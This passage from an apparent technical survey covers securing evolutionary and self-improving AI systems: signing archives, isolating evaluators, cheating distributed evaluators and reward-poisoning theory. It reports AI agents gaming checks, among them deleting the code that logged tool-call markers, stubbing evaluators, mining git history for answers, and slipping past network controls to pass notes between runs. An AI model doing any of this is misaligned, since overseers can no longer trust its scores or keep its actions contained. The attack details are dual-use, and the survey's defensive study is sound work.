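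Human review is another possible check, but it does not scale to the whole archive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes an AlphaEvolve run that generated and scored about 2,500 programs. Some of the best late programs contained comments about ideas like "Holographic Attention", probably because one prompt had asked for crazy suggestions. A reviewer would have had to work out what that code did despite its comments. A practical compromise is to use two signing keys. The first is applied automatically to admit candidates to the archive, and the second is held by a person who reads and tests the few programs due for deployment.

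### Signing models and builds in practice

Publishers of AI models already sign some of their files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes each file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so changing or removing any file makes verification fail.

The tool can use Sigstore, a free signing service that reduces the problem of stolen keys. A publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. The publisher signs with a temporary key and then discards it, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. An attacker can still take over the account, but the account's owner can check the log for signatures they did not make. The Update Framework, an older design for software updates, guards against replay by including version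 numbers and expiry dates in the signed data.

Build provenance is a signed statement of which source code, inputs and build service produced a file, so it records more than a publisher's signature does. SLSA, a widely used set of levels for such statements, requires at its third build level that build steps cannot access the signing key and that separate builds cannot influence each other. An evolving system needs the same separation between its candidates and its signer. An operator could list the parents, evaluator and proposer model as inputs, but SLSA has no standard field for a fitness score.

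The archive in *Evolution Under Fire* stores each program's parent, the edit that produced it and a hash of the result, but Wang and colleagues do not describe a signature. This record is enough to trace a program's history if the storage is secure. However, an intruder with write access could replace a program and its hash together. A signed quarantine for coding agents' skill libraries applies a similar idea to reusable code.

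### Keeping the objective out of reach

The simplest protection for an objective is read-only storage. The account that runs the candidates cannot change the target of 50 cm, and in some setups cannot read it either. This protects the target from the candidates, but not from an administrator or an intruder with an administrator's password.

A pinned hash detects changes to the evaluator made by anyone else. The operator records the evaluator's hash in advance, and the loop does not run if the current file fails to match. The evaluator also needs its own process, with separate memory and permissions, because code running in the same process can access its memory. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a model inspected the running program's call stack (the list of functions in progress) and found the answer that the scorer had already computed.

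In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested such protections separately on agents that train machine-learning models, using three tasks and two small language models. Scripted attacks tried to alter the evaluator and to read the test data during training, in 120 runs per model for each level of protection. The outcome was the same in every run.

| Protection | Altering the evaluator | Reading the test data |
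|---|---|---|
| None | succeeded | succeeded |
| Scoring by a trusted outside copy | blocked | succeeded |
| No access to test data during training | succeeded | blocked |
| Both | blocked | blocked |

In this experiment the hash only revealed that someone had changed the evaluator. The score stayed accurate because the outside copy computed it, regardless of any changes to the agent's version.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents with an ordinary instruction to improve the score. These agents changed the evaluation script in about half of the runs, but none of the changes affected the score once the outside copy was in use. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the script as an attempt, whatever its purpose, so the experiment does not show how often the agents were trying to cheat. Scoring from outside lengthened the median run by 25–31%, while full protection lengthened it by about 2% in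 control runs where the agent changed nothing.

Moving the tests to a separate container is not enough if the candidate's code also runs there. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which the strongest attacker succeeded in 63% of attempts against a separate, hardened verifier. SplitBench, the system by Houlamy and colleagues, therefore separates running the tests from judging the results.

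1. The agent works in its own environment, and SplitBench copies the finished work into a fresh one.
2. A trusted component, the Oracle, sends test inputs to the fresh environment.
3. The agent's code runs on those inputs and returns outputs.
4. The Oracle compares the outputs with the expected answers, which never leave it, and sets the score.

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two coding benchmarks, and the new scores agreed with the original graders' on 98.7% of attempts. Of 429 attacks written to test the conversions, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. They then let hostile agents read all the grading code except the answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the agents' attempts, and most of the rest succeeded because the original tests were too weak to tell a wrong solution from a right one. Houlamy and colleagues also found that the Oracle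 in one of their own conversions reserved as much memory as a candidate's output specified, which shows that an evaluator has to treat everything it receives from a candidate as hostile input.

A simulated tank suits this arrangement because there are no stored answers for a candidate to steal. The candidate sends an inflow, the simulator computes the new level in its own process, and the evaluator scores that level. On a real tank, the level has to come from a sensor.

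Evaluators can also hide the test conditions, for example by starting each trial at a secret random level, so that a candidate cannot fit itself to one known trial. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compared scores on visible and hidden tests as language-model agents repeatedly revised code. It found reward hacking, a better visible score without real improvement, in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and in 46.8% of attempts at algorithm problems. Write protection would not prevent this, because an agent can fit its code to the visible tests without changing them. But *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added very little to the detection of cheating on programming problems, while a language model acting as judge did well in clear cases.

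### A locked file with the wrong content

If someone changes the tank's target level from 50 to 80 cm the day before the operator pins the evaluator's hash, the hash will match at every later check. The storage is read-only and the evaluator runs in its own process, but the search still produces signed programs that hold the level at 80 cm. The defences now protect the attacker's edit, and anyone who tries to correct it without the operator's authority will trigger the alarm.

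The same can happen when the target is correctly set to 50 cm but the sensor reads 10 cm low. A program that keeps the water at 60 cm gets a reading of 50 cm and scores 0, while one that keeps it at the correct 50 cm gets a reading of 40 cm and scores −6,000 over a ten-minute trial. The wrong program therefore scores higher even though nobody has tampered with the evaluator.

Coding benchmarks have similar problems. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, describes a benchmark whose public repository includes all 5,000 questions and their answers. Isolating the grader does not help when the agent can read the answers elsewhere. Roesner and Kohno kept the tests and reference solutions out of the agents' environment until scoring, but poisoned tasks still corrupted the agents.

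### Programs that tampered with their own scores

The programs that an objective scores can also attack it, even without an outside attacker. The clearest evolutionary example comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. In long sessions, its language model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text without running any tool. Zhang and colleagues set the system to evolve agents that did this less.

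To measure progress, the researchers had the agent's code log a marker whenever it really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two rounds of changes by removing the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector could no longer catch them. Another agent scored 1.67 without such a trick.

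The functions that checked for markers were hidden from the agents throughout this run. Zhang and colleagues saw more cheating when the functions were visible, but hiding them was not enough, because they relied on evidence that the agents' own code produced. A controller that writes its own performance log would have the same weakness, even if it could not modify the evaluator.

Kramár and colleagues found a different fault while using AlphaEvolve to search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so early runs sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the servers running the model. Counting a missing response as a failure mitigated the problem.

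The tank's fitness formula has the same fault if the evaluator skips missing readings. A program that stays 3 cm off target for 600 readings scores −1,800, but the same program scores −30 if it crashes the logger after ten readings. Giving each missing reading the largest possible error, 50 cm, would remove the incentive to crash the logger.

Coding agents account for most of the other cases. Houlamy and colleagues list a model that replaced the evaluator with a stub that accepted every submission, and an agent that commented out a failing check in the code it was supposed to fix. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark, often by trying to steal the grading rubric.

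In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests got past network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face while looking for material related to their tasks. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the agents did this through a package server they were allowed to use. They had earlier used the same server to pass notes between runs. Restricting which addresses a candidate can contact would not have prevented the break-in or the note-passing. The notes could also have connected runs that the designers assumed were independent.

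### Answers left in the git history

The best-measured form of this behaviour comes from a mistake in how people build coding benchmarks. A typical task copies a software project, restores it to just before someone fixed a bug, and asks an agent to fix that bug. Git keeps later commits unless somebody removes them, so the agent may be able to find the fix in the project's history. NIST, the US standards institute, lists this among known forms of cheating in agent evaluations.

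Poolside, a company that trains coding models, had a model find such a leak during training. The model's score on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have topped the leaderboard. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin traced the jump to fixes in the git history. After they removed the history, agents looked for solutions on GitHub, then in web archives and package registries. Telling the model not to cheat reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

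Other teams compared scores before and after removing the leak. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, and GPT-5.4's fell by 3.32 points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on a multilingual benchmark. None scored higher after the leak was removed, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost the most, 8.0 points.

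In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor. A language model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. Opus found a fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and in the git history in 9%. Closing both routes lowered its score from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so Opus could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer.

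The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Jain found that Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell by less than one point, while the other team had measured a drop of nearly seven, even though Cursor also restricted internet access. He notes that the gaps vary with the prompts.

Gui tested whether models still look for answers when there are none to find. He ran nine models on 20 difficult tasks with no network access and no later commits in the history. Nearly all of them searched anyway, and some moved on from the project's history to Git's internal storage and the rest of the disk. Opus 4.8 did not, apart from one inspection of installed packages that Gui considers normal work. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Jain's audit of Opus 4.8 makes that hard to accept as a general statement. The two studies used different tasks, tools and settings,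 and Gui did not test any GPT models.

An evolved controller could exploit a comparable leak. Suppose the tank's evaluator varies the pump's draw during each trial according to a stored schedule. A candidate that could read the schedule would raise the inflow just before each increase and score almost perfectly, then do worse on the real tank, which has no such schedule. This example is extrapolated from coding agents, but candidates should still receive only the sensor readings they will have in operation, since the precaution takes little effort.

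### The trusted controller in *Evolution Under Fire*

*Evolution Under Fire*, published in November 2026, combines many of these precautions in a working evolutionary system. The system evolves safety harnesses, which are programs that surround a language-model agent and determine what it reads and which actions it may take. The harnesses are meant to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. "Controller" here means the program that runs the search.

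Wang and colleagues let the search change only the candidate harness. One language model diagnoses the parent's failures with read-only access to the evidence, and another submits a list of file changes. A trusted controller applies those changes to a copy of the parent, runs the tests, computes the scores and keeps the archive. The language models cannot alter the benchmark, the evaluator or past results.

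Before running a new candidate, the controller checks the complete package. It allows at most 128 files and 4 MiB in total, and rejects the following:

- symbolic links, hard links and paths that lead outside the package
- version-control data
- generated bytecode

Wang and colleagues do not explain each rule. The likely reasons are that a link can point to a file that changes after the check, that version-control data can contain answers, and that compiled bytecode may not match the source beside it, as in the Rockwell case. A system like FINCH, whose candidates are bytecode, would need a different rule, such as accepting only a single bytecode file.

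The controller then makes the package read-only so that it cannot change between being checked and being run. The candidate runs in a separate process with no network access or passwords and cannot start other processes. It can read only its own files and Python's standard library. To use the language model or a tool, it sends a request, and trusted code outside the process carries it out. Each test run allows at most 16 model calls, so a candidate cannot improve its score by using more computing power.

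Candidates must also pass a gate before they can become parents. Each must keep at least 80% of the original harness's successes on every required measure of usefulness, because a harness that blocked every action would be safe but useless. Candidates that fail stay in the archive as examples for the language models to learn from, so if an attacker planted a candidate there, it could still influence later code after the gate had rejected it.

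In 560 test cases with injected instructions, the selected harness reduced the attack success rate from 50.4% to 3.0%, and the agent completed slightly more of its legitimate tasks. These figures measure how well the evolved harness resists prompt injection, not how secure the boundary around the search is, since Wang and colleagues did not attack that boundary. They do show that a search can make large gains even when it cannot alter any part of its own evaluation.

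### Does a fixed boundary limit self-improvement?

A common objection to this kind of design is that a system cannot improve the parts it is forbidden to change. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this, as progress slowed early when they kept the agent that writes the modifications fixed instead of letting it improve along with the others. They also suggest that their fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive may have limited the system's progress.

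But the experiment froze the part that proposes changes, whereas the defences above freeze the part that judges them. The agents had no control over the evaluator in the main runs either, and the best agent's score on the benchmark SWE-bench still rose from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues themselves propose an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

A stronger version of the objection is that fixed tests can eventually stop giving a search new information. Wang and colleagues addressed this by evolving new attacks in a separate process and adding them to the tests. They then compared searches with and without the new attacks, using the same starting point and budget. Among candidates at least as useful as their selected harness, the best one from the search with new attacks let through 17 of 560 benchmark attacks, compared with 146 for the best one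 from the search without them.

Trusted code added a new attack to the tests only if the attack succeeded while the agent still completed the user's task. The tests could therefore grow without giving the candidate harnesses any control over them, but the language model that writes the attacks is another component that someone could compromise.

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, has no fixed boundary around what it can rewrite. *Goedel Machines* explains that it may change any part of itself, including its objective, if it can first prove that the change is better according to the old objective. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so their system relies on tests instead. Even a perfect proof would inherit any error in the original objective. If an attacker had set the tank's first target to 80 cm, the machine could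 replace that target only if doing so helped it hold 80 cm.

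## Proofs and simulations: false fitness scores and tampered rewards

A locked objective does not guarantee correct scores, because the evaluator that applies it may run on somebody else's computer. Scoring can take up most of the computing time in a large search, so operators spread it over many machines. Desell, Anderson and colleagues (2010) studied this arrangement in *An Analysis of Massively Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms*, for scientific models whose scores take a great deal of computation. In volunteer computing, members of the public lend a project their idle computers in return for credits or similar rewards. Some volunteers send back made-up results to collect the credit without doing the work, and a few do it only to cause damage. Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty machine can return anything, including an answer chosen to mislead.

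The evolutionary studies of this problem used bit strings rather than control programs, and the studies of tampered rewards used reinforcement learners. Applying either set of results to an evolving controller is an extrapolation.

### Convergence with cheating evaluators

*Convergence Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Crash-Faults and Cheaters* (Muszynski, Varrette and Bouvry, 2012) distinguishes crash faults, in which a machine drops out and its results are lost, from cheating faults, in which a machine returns an altered result. Earlier experiments had suggested that evolutionary search tolerates both fairly well. The paper gave the first formal analysis, including a proof of convergence. A search converges if the probability that it has found and kept an optimal candidate approaches 1 as the rounds go on.

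*Cheating-Tolerance of Parallel and Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms in Desktop Grids* (Muszynski, 2015) extends the analysis, starting with the (1+1) algorithm, the smallest evolutionary search, which keeps one parent, makes one mutated child and retains whichever scores higher. It then covers algorithms with a whole population. Some of these searches provably converge despite cheaters and others provably do not. The selection mechanism, the rule that decides which candidates survive and reproduce, is crucial to whether a search converges.

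Under some selection rules, one false score can effectively end a search. Take OneMax, a standard test problem in which the score is the number of 1s in a string, here of 100 bits. Suppose the parent in a (1+1) search has 60 ones, but a tampered evaluator reports the maximum score of 100. If the loop stores that score, it will reject every correctly scored child that is not perfect, including one with 61 ones. When each bit flips with a probability of 1 in 100, the chance that the next child is perfect is 0.01⁴⁰ × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁸¹.

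The loop could avoid this by scoring the parent again in every round. A false high score would then last for only one round, but each round would require two evaluations instead of one, and an occasional false low score would remove a good parent.

In a population, the damage depends on how the algorithm picks parents. Suppose 99 candidates have honest scores of 60 and one impostor, a bad candidate, has a false score of 100,000. Under proportional selection, where a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total score, the impostor gets 100,000 / 105,940 of the picks, or 94%. Under binary tournament selection, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and picks the one with the higher score. The impostor wins every tournament it is drawn for, but it is drawn for only 1 − 0.99² of them, or about 2%, and exaggerating its score further would not change that.

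If the evaluators score the impostor's children honestly, the children lose to better candidates, so they do not inherit the false score as they would a backdoor. The impostor can still survive indefinitely, because many algorithms are elitist, meaning that they copy the best recorded candidate into each new generation. If the scale has a known maximum, no honestly scored candidate can outrank an impostor with that score. The water tank has such a scale, with 0 as the best possible fitness. Operators who deploy the candidate with the best recorded fitness at the end of the run may deploy the impostor.

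Some distributed searches have no central list of candidates. In his thesis, Muszynski analysed one design in which candidates mate only with their neighbours, and a gossip protocol called Newscast keeps changing those neighbours by having machines exchange contact lists. Muszynski gave necessary conditions for this design to converge and showed that cheaters could affect its evolution only by tampering with the connections between machines. However, very few cheaters could split the network, and Muszynski proposed countermeasures. A related design, the cellular algorithm, gives each candidate a fixed place on a grid, where it mates with those next to it. Muszynski, Varrette and colleagues (2015) tested distributed versions on standard problems and found that they also withstood cheating.

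### Cotta's simulation of evaluators that invert the score

Proofs of convergence describe what happens eventually, and an operator also needs to know how much a given rate of cheating costs. Carlos Cotta measured this in *On the Performance of Evolutionary Algorithms with Unreliable Fitness Information*, one of the papers in *Evo\* 2023 Late-Breaking Abstracts*, edited by Mora and Esparcia-Alcázar (2023). In the simulation, each request for a score returns a false result with probability p, and the algorithm cannot tell which results are false. Cotta defined two kinds of cheating evaluator:

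- A randomizer returns a score unrelated to the candidate, in practice the true score of some other candidate evaluated earlier. It represents a volunteer who wants credit without doing the work.
- An inverter reflects the true score within the range seen so far, returning f_max − (f − f_min), where f is the true score and f_max and f_min are the highest and lowest so far. It represents someone who wants to steer the search the wrong way.

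If scores so far range from 35 to 80, an inverter reports 75 for a candidate whose true score is 40, and 37 for one whose true score is 78.

The published results concentrate on inverters and two problems with 100-bit strings, OneMax and LeadingOnes. OneMax counts all the 1s in a string, while LeadingOnes counts only those before the first 0, so the string 1101111111 scores 9 on OneMax but 2 on LeadingOnes. The algorithm had a population of 100 and used binary tournaments. It combined two parents with probability 0.9, flipped each bit with probability 1/100, and carried the best recorded candidate into the next generation. Cotta raised p from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05 and made 50 runs of a million evaluations each for every setting on each problem.

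On OneMax, the best candidate was about as good as without cheating, except at extreme values of p, but the search took much longer to find it. Cotta measured the slowdown as the average number of evaluations needed to come within a given distance of the optimum, divided by the number needed at p = 0. This ratio approached ten at the higher rates of cheating, and the search sometimes never came within the smallest distances. The population also stayed much more varied than normal, because impostors kept surviving on their false scores.

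On LeadingOnes, the search no longer reached the optimum consistently at any p above 0, and the results got markedly worse as p rose.

Cotta attributes the resistance of OneMax to its simplicity, but the inverter's formula suggests a more specific reason. Suppose that late in a OneMax run, the scores seen so far range from 35 to 90 and most of the population is near 85. An inverter reports 40 for a candidate that scores 85. The search loses a good candidate but has many others like it, and the false score creates no impostor. On LeadingOnes, flipping the first bit turns a score of 85 into 0, the lowest possible, and the inverter then reports the highest score seen so far. With 100 children per generation and a mutation rate of 1/100, about one child per generation has that flip. At p = 0.2, this produces a top-scoring impostor about every five generations, or about 2,000 in a run of a million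 evaluations.

A control program is probably more like LeadingOnes than OneMax in this respect, since one changed instruction can ruin it, but nobody has measured this for evolved controllers.

Two features of the simulation make the attack look milder than it might be. Cotta judged each run by the best true score among all the candidates it generated, which an operator with unreliable evaluators cannot see. A run can therefore count as nearly unharmed even if the operator would have deployed an impostor. An inverter also never reports more than the highest true score so far, a limit that an attacker able to report any number would not have. Because of that limit, the next honestly scored candidate to set a new record outranks every impostor.

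### False scores compared with ordinary noise

Evolutionary algorithms cope well with honest measurement error. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) analyses two algorithms that make λ children per round from one parent. The (1+λ) algorithm keeps the parent if no child beats it, while the (1,λ) algorithm always replaces the parent with the best child. Before each evaluation, noise flips each of the string's n bits with probability q/n, so the algorithm sees the score of a slightly different string. If q stays bounded as n grows, both algorithms still solve OneMax in an expected

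O(n log n + nλ log log λ / log λ)

evaluations, provided that λ is moderately large. O(·) here means "at most a constant multiple of". This is the same order of growth as without noise.

With q = 1, noise flips an average of one bit, so the reported score is rarely more than a point or two away from the true one. Cotta points out that false scores, by contrast, don't cluster around the true value. In the OneMax example above, the inverter reported 40 for a true score of 85. A method that averages out small errors can therefore fail against deliberately false scores.

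An attacker can also leave the scoring alone and tamper with candidates as they move between machines. *Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms with Adversarial Corruption*, a paper in *FOGA '25* (2025), proves an upper limit on how much this slows the (1+λ) algorithm on OneMax. The limit depends on the population size, the number of compromised machines and the attacker's budget. The paper also proves that some attackers can prevent the (1,λ) algorithm from optimising efficiently. A plausible reason for the difference is that only the (1+λ) algorithm can keep an undamaged parent when every child is bad.

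Experiments on MaxCut, the problem of dividing a network into two parts with the most links between them, gave the opposite ranking. The (1,λ) algorithm was more robust, and weak corruption sometimes improved its results, perhaps by helping the search escape dead ends. Keeping the best parent is therefore a sensible protection against corrupted candidates on simple problems, but the proof for OneMax does not establish this for harder ones. When the scores are false, as in the (1+1) example, keeping the parent can preserve a poor candidate with a falsely high score.

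### Scoring each candidate several times

The usual defence against cheating evaluators is to send each candidate to several of them and accept the score that most of them report. Suppose each evaluator independently returns a false score with probability p = 0.2, and that all false scores for a candidate agree with each other, which is the worst case. A majority of three is wrong if two or three of the evaluators cheat:

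3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

For five evaluators, the same calculation gives 0.058. The benefit is greater when cheating is rare, and much smaller when it is common.

| Evaluations per candidate | Wrong at p = 0.1 | Wrong at p = 0.2 | Wrong at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 3.3% | 29.0% |

At p = 0.5, voting does not help. Even at p = 0.2, a majority vote of five still gives a false score more than 5% of the time, and 5% was enough to spoil LeadingOnes in Cotta's simulation. Randomizers are easier to defeat than inverters because two random scores seldom agree, so the loop usually finds no majority and can collect more evaluations.

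Averaging the reports protects less well against an attacker than taking the majority. If two evaluators report 60 and a third reports 1,000,000, the average is over 333,000, while the majority is 60. On a real plant, two honest trials of the same program rarely give identical scores, so an exact majority may not exist. The median of three scores is a reasonable substitute, since a single cheater cannot push it outside the range of the two honest scores.

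All of these figures assume that evaluators cheat independently. *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* observes that volunteer projects usually vote on only two or three results, which doesn't protect against volunteers who agree to give the same wrong answer. One person with many accounts can do this alone, and if they control all three evaluators for a candidate, they can make the vote unanimous for a false score.

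Majority voting also adds a lot of computing work, usually at least 100%, according to *Adaptive Cheat Detection in Decentralized Volunteer Computing with Untrusted Nodes*. In the paper's own method, honest participants check some of the results, and each adjusts how much it checks to the number of active participants. With 1,000 participants, this detects 99.9% of cheating and adds 50.6% to the computing work. It also resists colluding cheaters, because it does not depend on a vote. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (2025) considers another combination, in which a central machine sends copies of each task to several workers, a limited number of them malicious, and also computes some tasks itself.

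An evolutionary search can save effort by checking some candidates more carefully than others. Most candidates score badly and disappear within a round, but a new record holder may remain for the rest of the run. In a loop with 100 candidates per generation, rescoring each new record holder three times before storing it adds at most 3% to the evaluations. If each score is independently falsified with probability p = 0.2, the chance that all three new scores are false is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so rescoring would almost always reveal a disagreement. The search would still lose good candidates to false low scores, but later rounds can often find those again. A search for LeadingOnes or a control program might need extra checks elsewhere too. None of these studies tested this scheme.

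### Why voting cannot repair a changed objective

Suppose someone has changed the tank's target from 50 to 80 cm. Every honest evaluator now reports −18,000 for a program that keeps the level at 50 cm. A majority vote cannot recover the right score, however many evaluators take part, because independent checking only removes errors that differ between evaluators. A faulty sensor shared by all the evaluators causes the same problem.

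Errors that the evaluators share are particularly harmful because evolution can adapt to them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a population in which fitness is a sum,

f = f_C + f_D,

where f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving the evaluator. The two parts are independent, and each has a highest value that the search can reach. The highest total combines the best of both, so if evolution drives average fitness to that total, it must also drive deception to its maximum. The model concerns AI systems that design their successors, but the arithmetic applies to any trait that earns unjustified points. A random false score helps one candidate once. A scoring error that always favours the same trait helps every descendant that has it, and selection spreads the trait through the population.

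Lin and colleagues similarly argue that a variant of a self-evolving agent that only appears safe during evaluation can outscore one that is really safe, because safety somewhat reduces performance. Preventing this would require an evaluation that is reliable for every possible input, since a deceptive variant only has to do well on the inputs tested. The date-triggered program in the tank archive misbehaves only on inputs that the evaluation doesn't test, so five honest evaluators would all give it a perfect score.

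### Letting every machine check each improvement

*Byzantine-Resilient Learning Beyond Gradients* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) has every machine check the winner itself instead of voting on scores. The method relies on improvements taking many attempts to find but only one evaluation to check. The search adjusts a model's parameters θ as follows.

1. All the machines start with the same θ. Each one generates random changes β from short numbers called seeds, and tests θ + σβ, where σ sets the size of the change.
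2. A machine that finds a sufficient improvement broadcasts the seed and the resulting score. The seed takes up less than 16 bytes, however large the model is.
3. Every other machine recreates β from the seed, runs the evaluation once and rejects the change if the improvement is not real.
4. The machines agree on which valid change came first, adopt it and start again from the new θ.

For the last step, a closed group of known machines can use a total order broadcast, a standard protocol that delivers messages to all honest machines in the same order. An open network can use proof of work, which Bitcoin uses to choose who adds the next entry. Kucharavy and colleagues prove that the closed-group version tolerates as many malicious machines as its broadcast protocol does.

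A false high score does little damage here, since every honest machine repeats the evaluation before accepting the change. But the proofs assume that all the machines have the same data and that the same θ always gets exactly the same score. A simulated tank can meet these conditions, but a real one cannot because trials vary and remote machines cannot rerun them. The machines also share one scoring function, so if somebody changes its target to 80 cm, they will all accept changes that score well against the wrong target.

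### When an attacker can buy a behaviour

The work on cheating evaluators treats the attack mainly as a rate of false scores, while research on reward poisoning examines how much tampering an attacker needs to produce a particular behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chooses actions and receives a numerical reward, the counterpart of fitness. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. An attacker who changes the rewards can make a bad policy look like the best one.

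Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, established exactly when this is cheap for one class of problems. The agent acts for T episodes of H steps each. A list of d numbers, the features φ(s, a), describes action a in state s, and the reward at step h is

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h,

where the list of weights θ_h is the same for all states and actions. The probabilities of moving to the next state are linear in the features too. Such a problem is called a linear Markov decision process, or linear MDP.

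The attacker knows all of this, wants the agent to follow a target policy π†, and sees each reward r before deciding whether to change it to r̂. The total change is the sum of |r − r̂| over all rewards. The agent is a no-regret learner, which means that it follows anything other than the apparently best policy in only a vanishing share of episodes. The problem is attackable if the attacker can make any such learner follow π† in all but a vanishing share of episodes while the total change grows more slowly than T, so that the average change per episode shrinks towards zero.

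The theorem reduces this question to an optimisation problem. Let Q†(s, a) be the total reward that the agent expects from taking action a in state s and continuing from there, calculated with the false weights θ†. The attacker chooses the false weights to make the gap ε as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ ε + Q†(s, a) for every other action a
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h
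3. ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d

The first two constraints apply at every step, in every state that the target policy can reach. The first makes the target action look better than the other actions by at least ε. The second leaves the reward for the target action unchanged, so the attacker alters no rewards while the agent follows the target policy. The third keeps the false weights within the model's limits for real ones. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve. The problem is attackable if and only if the largest possible gap, ε*, is greater than 0.

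The proof that a positive gap is sufficient describes the attack. The attacker changes the reward only when the agent departs from the target policy. As the agent learns to treat that policy as the best one, it departs less and less often, so the attacker makes fewer changes.

To prove the converse, it is enough to find one learner that resists attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm with no special defences. If an attack could succeed against it with total reward tampering that grew more slowly than T, the learner's estimated values would provide false weights that satisfy the conditions, contradicting the assumption that none exist. They call problems with no such weights intrinsically robust. To force the target policy in one of these problems, an attacker must change the rewards by a total amount that grows in proportion to T.

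### A case with two actions

The smallest example has one state, one step and two actions. Action A earns 1 and action B earns 0.5. The attacker wants the agent to choose B.

Suppose first that each action has its own feature, with φ(A) = (1, 0) and φ(B) = (0, 1). The true weights are then (1, 0.5). The second condition fixes the weight for B at 0.5 but does not restrict the weight for A. The attacker can set it to 0, which makes B look better by 0.5. (The norm limit would allow an even lower weight, but the theorem requires only a gap above 0.) Each time the agent tries A, the attacker changes the reward from 1 to 0. If the agent tries A in 100 of 10,000 episodes, these changes total 100.

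Now suppose both actions share a single feature, with φ(A) = 1 and φ(B) = 0.5, and the true weight is 1. To leave B's reward unchanged, the attacker needs 0.5 × θ† = 0.5, so θ† must also be 1. A then still earns 1 and B 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the attack is not feasible.

It helps to see what happens if the attacker tries anyway and pays 0 for every A. After n_A trials of A and n_B trials of B, the usual least-squares estimate of the weight is

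θ̂ = 0.25 n_B / (n_A + 0.25 n_B).

The weight is positive once the agent has tried B. Because the agent estimates that A is worth twice as much as B, a positive weight always makes A look better, so the agent keeps choosing A and the attacker has to keep tampering with the rewards. To make B look better, the attacker would need a negative weight, which would also require changing the reward for B in nearly every episode.

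The protection comes entirely from the agent's assumption that the two rewards are linked, which is true in the example. If a designer imposed a false link to gain robustness, the agent would learn the wrong thing even without an attacker.

### Tests on simulated robots

Real control problems are rarely linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find features that made three simulated control tasks approximately linear, then applied the test to the result. The training is partly random, so the same task could test as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. They collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust versions of each task and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. The attacker tried to make a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah run backwards, send a car up the wrong hill in MountainCar, or hold a pendulum sideways instead of upright.

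| Task | Predicted vulnerable: attack reached its goal | Predicted robust: attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

A second measure, whether the attacker's spending tapered off, gave slightly better agreement: 100% for the vulnerable versions and 92–95% for the robust ones.

The predictions are good, but a defender should be careful with the right-hand column. The attack did not clearly fail in 7–12% of the versions that the test classified as robust. The experiments used linear approximations of the tasks, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for the original task. One task could produce both robust and non-robust approximations, so "robust" describes the task together with a particular set of features.

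They also considered an attacker who does not initially know the rewards or the dynamics. This attacker first steers the agent towards the target while learning how the environment works, then switches to penalising departures. Under additional assumptions about the learner and the data, the total attack cost grows no faster than about T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes. Ignoring constant factors, this would be 1,000 for 10,000 episodes and a million for 100 million episodes, so the cost per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Not knowing the environment raises the attack cost but does not prevent the attack. The failure of this method would not prove the problem safe, because another attack might succeed.

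### Learners trained against tampered rewards

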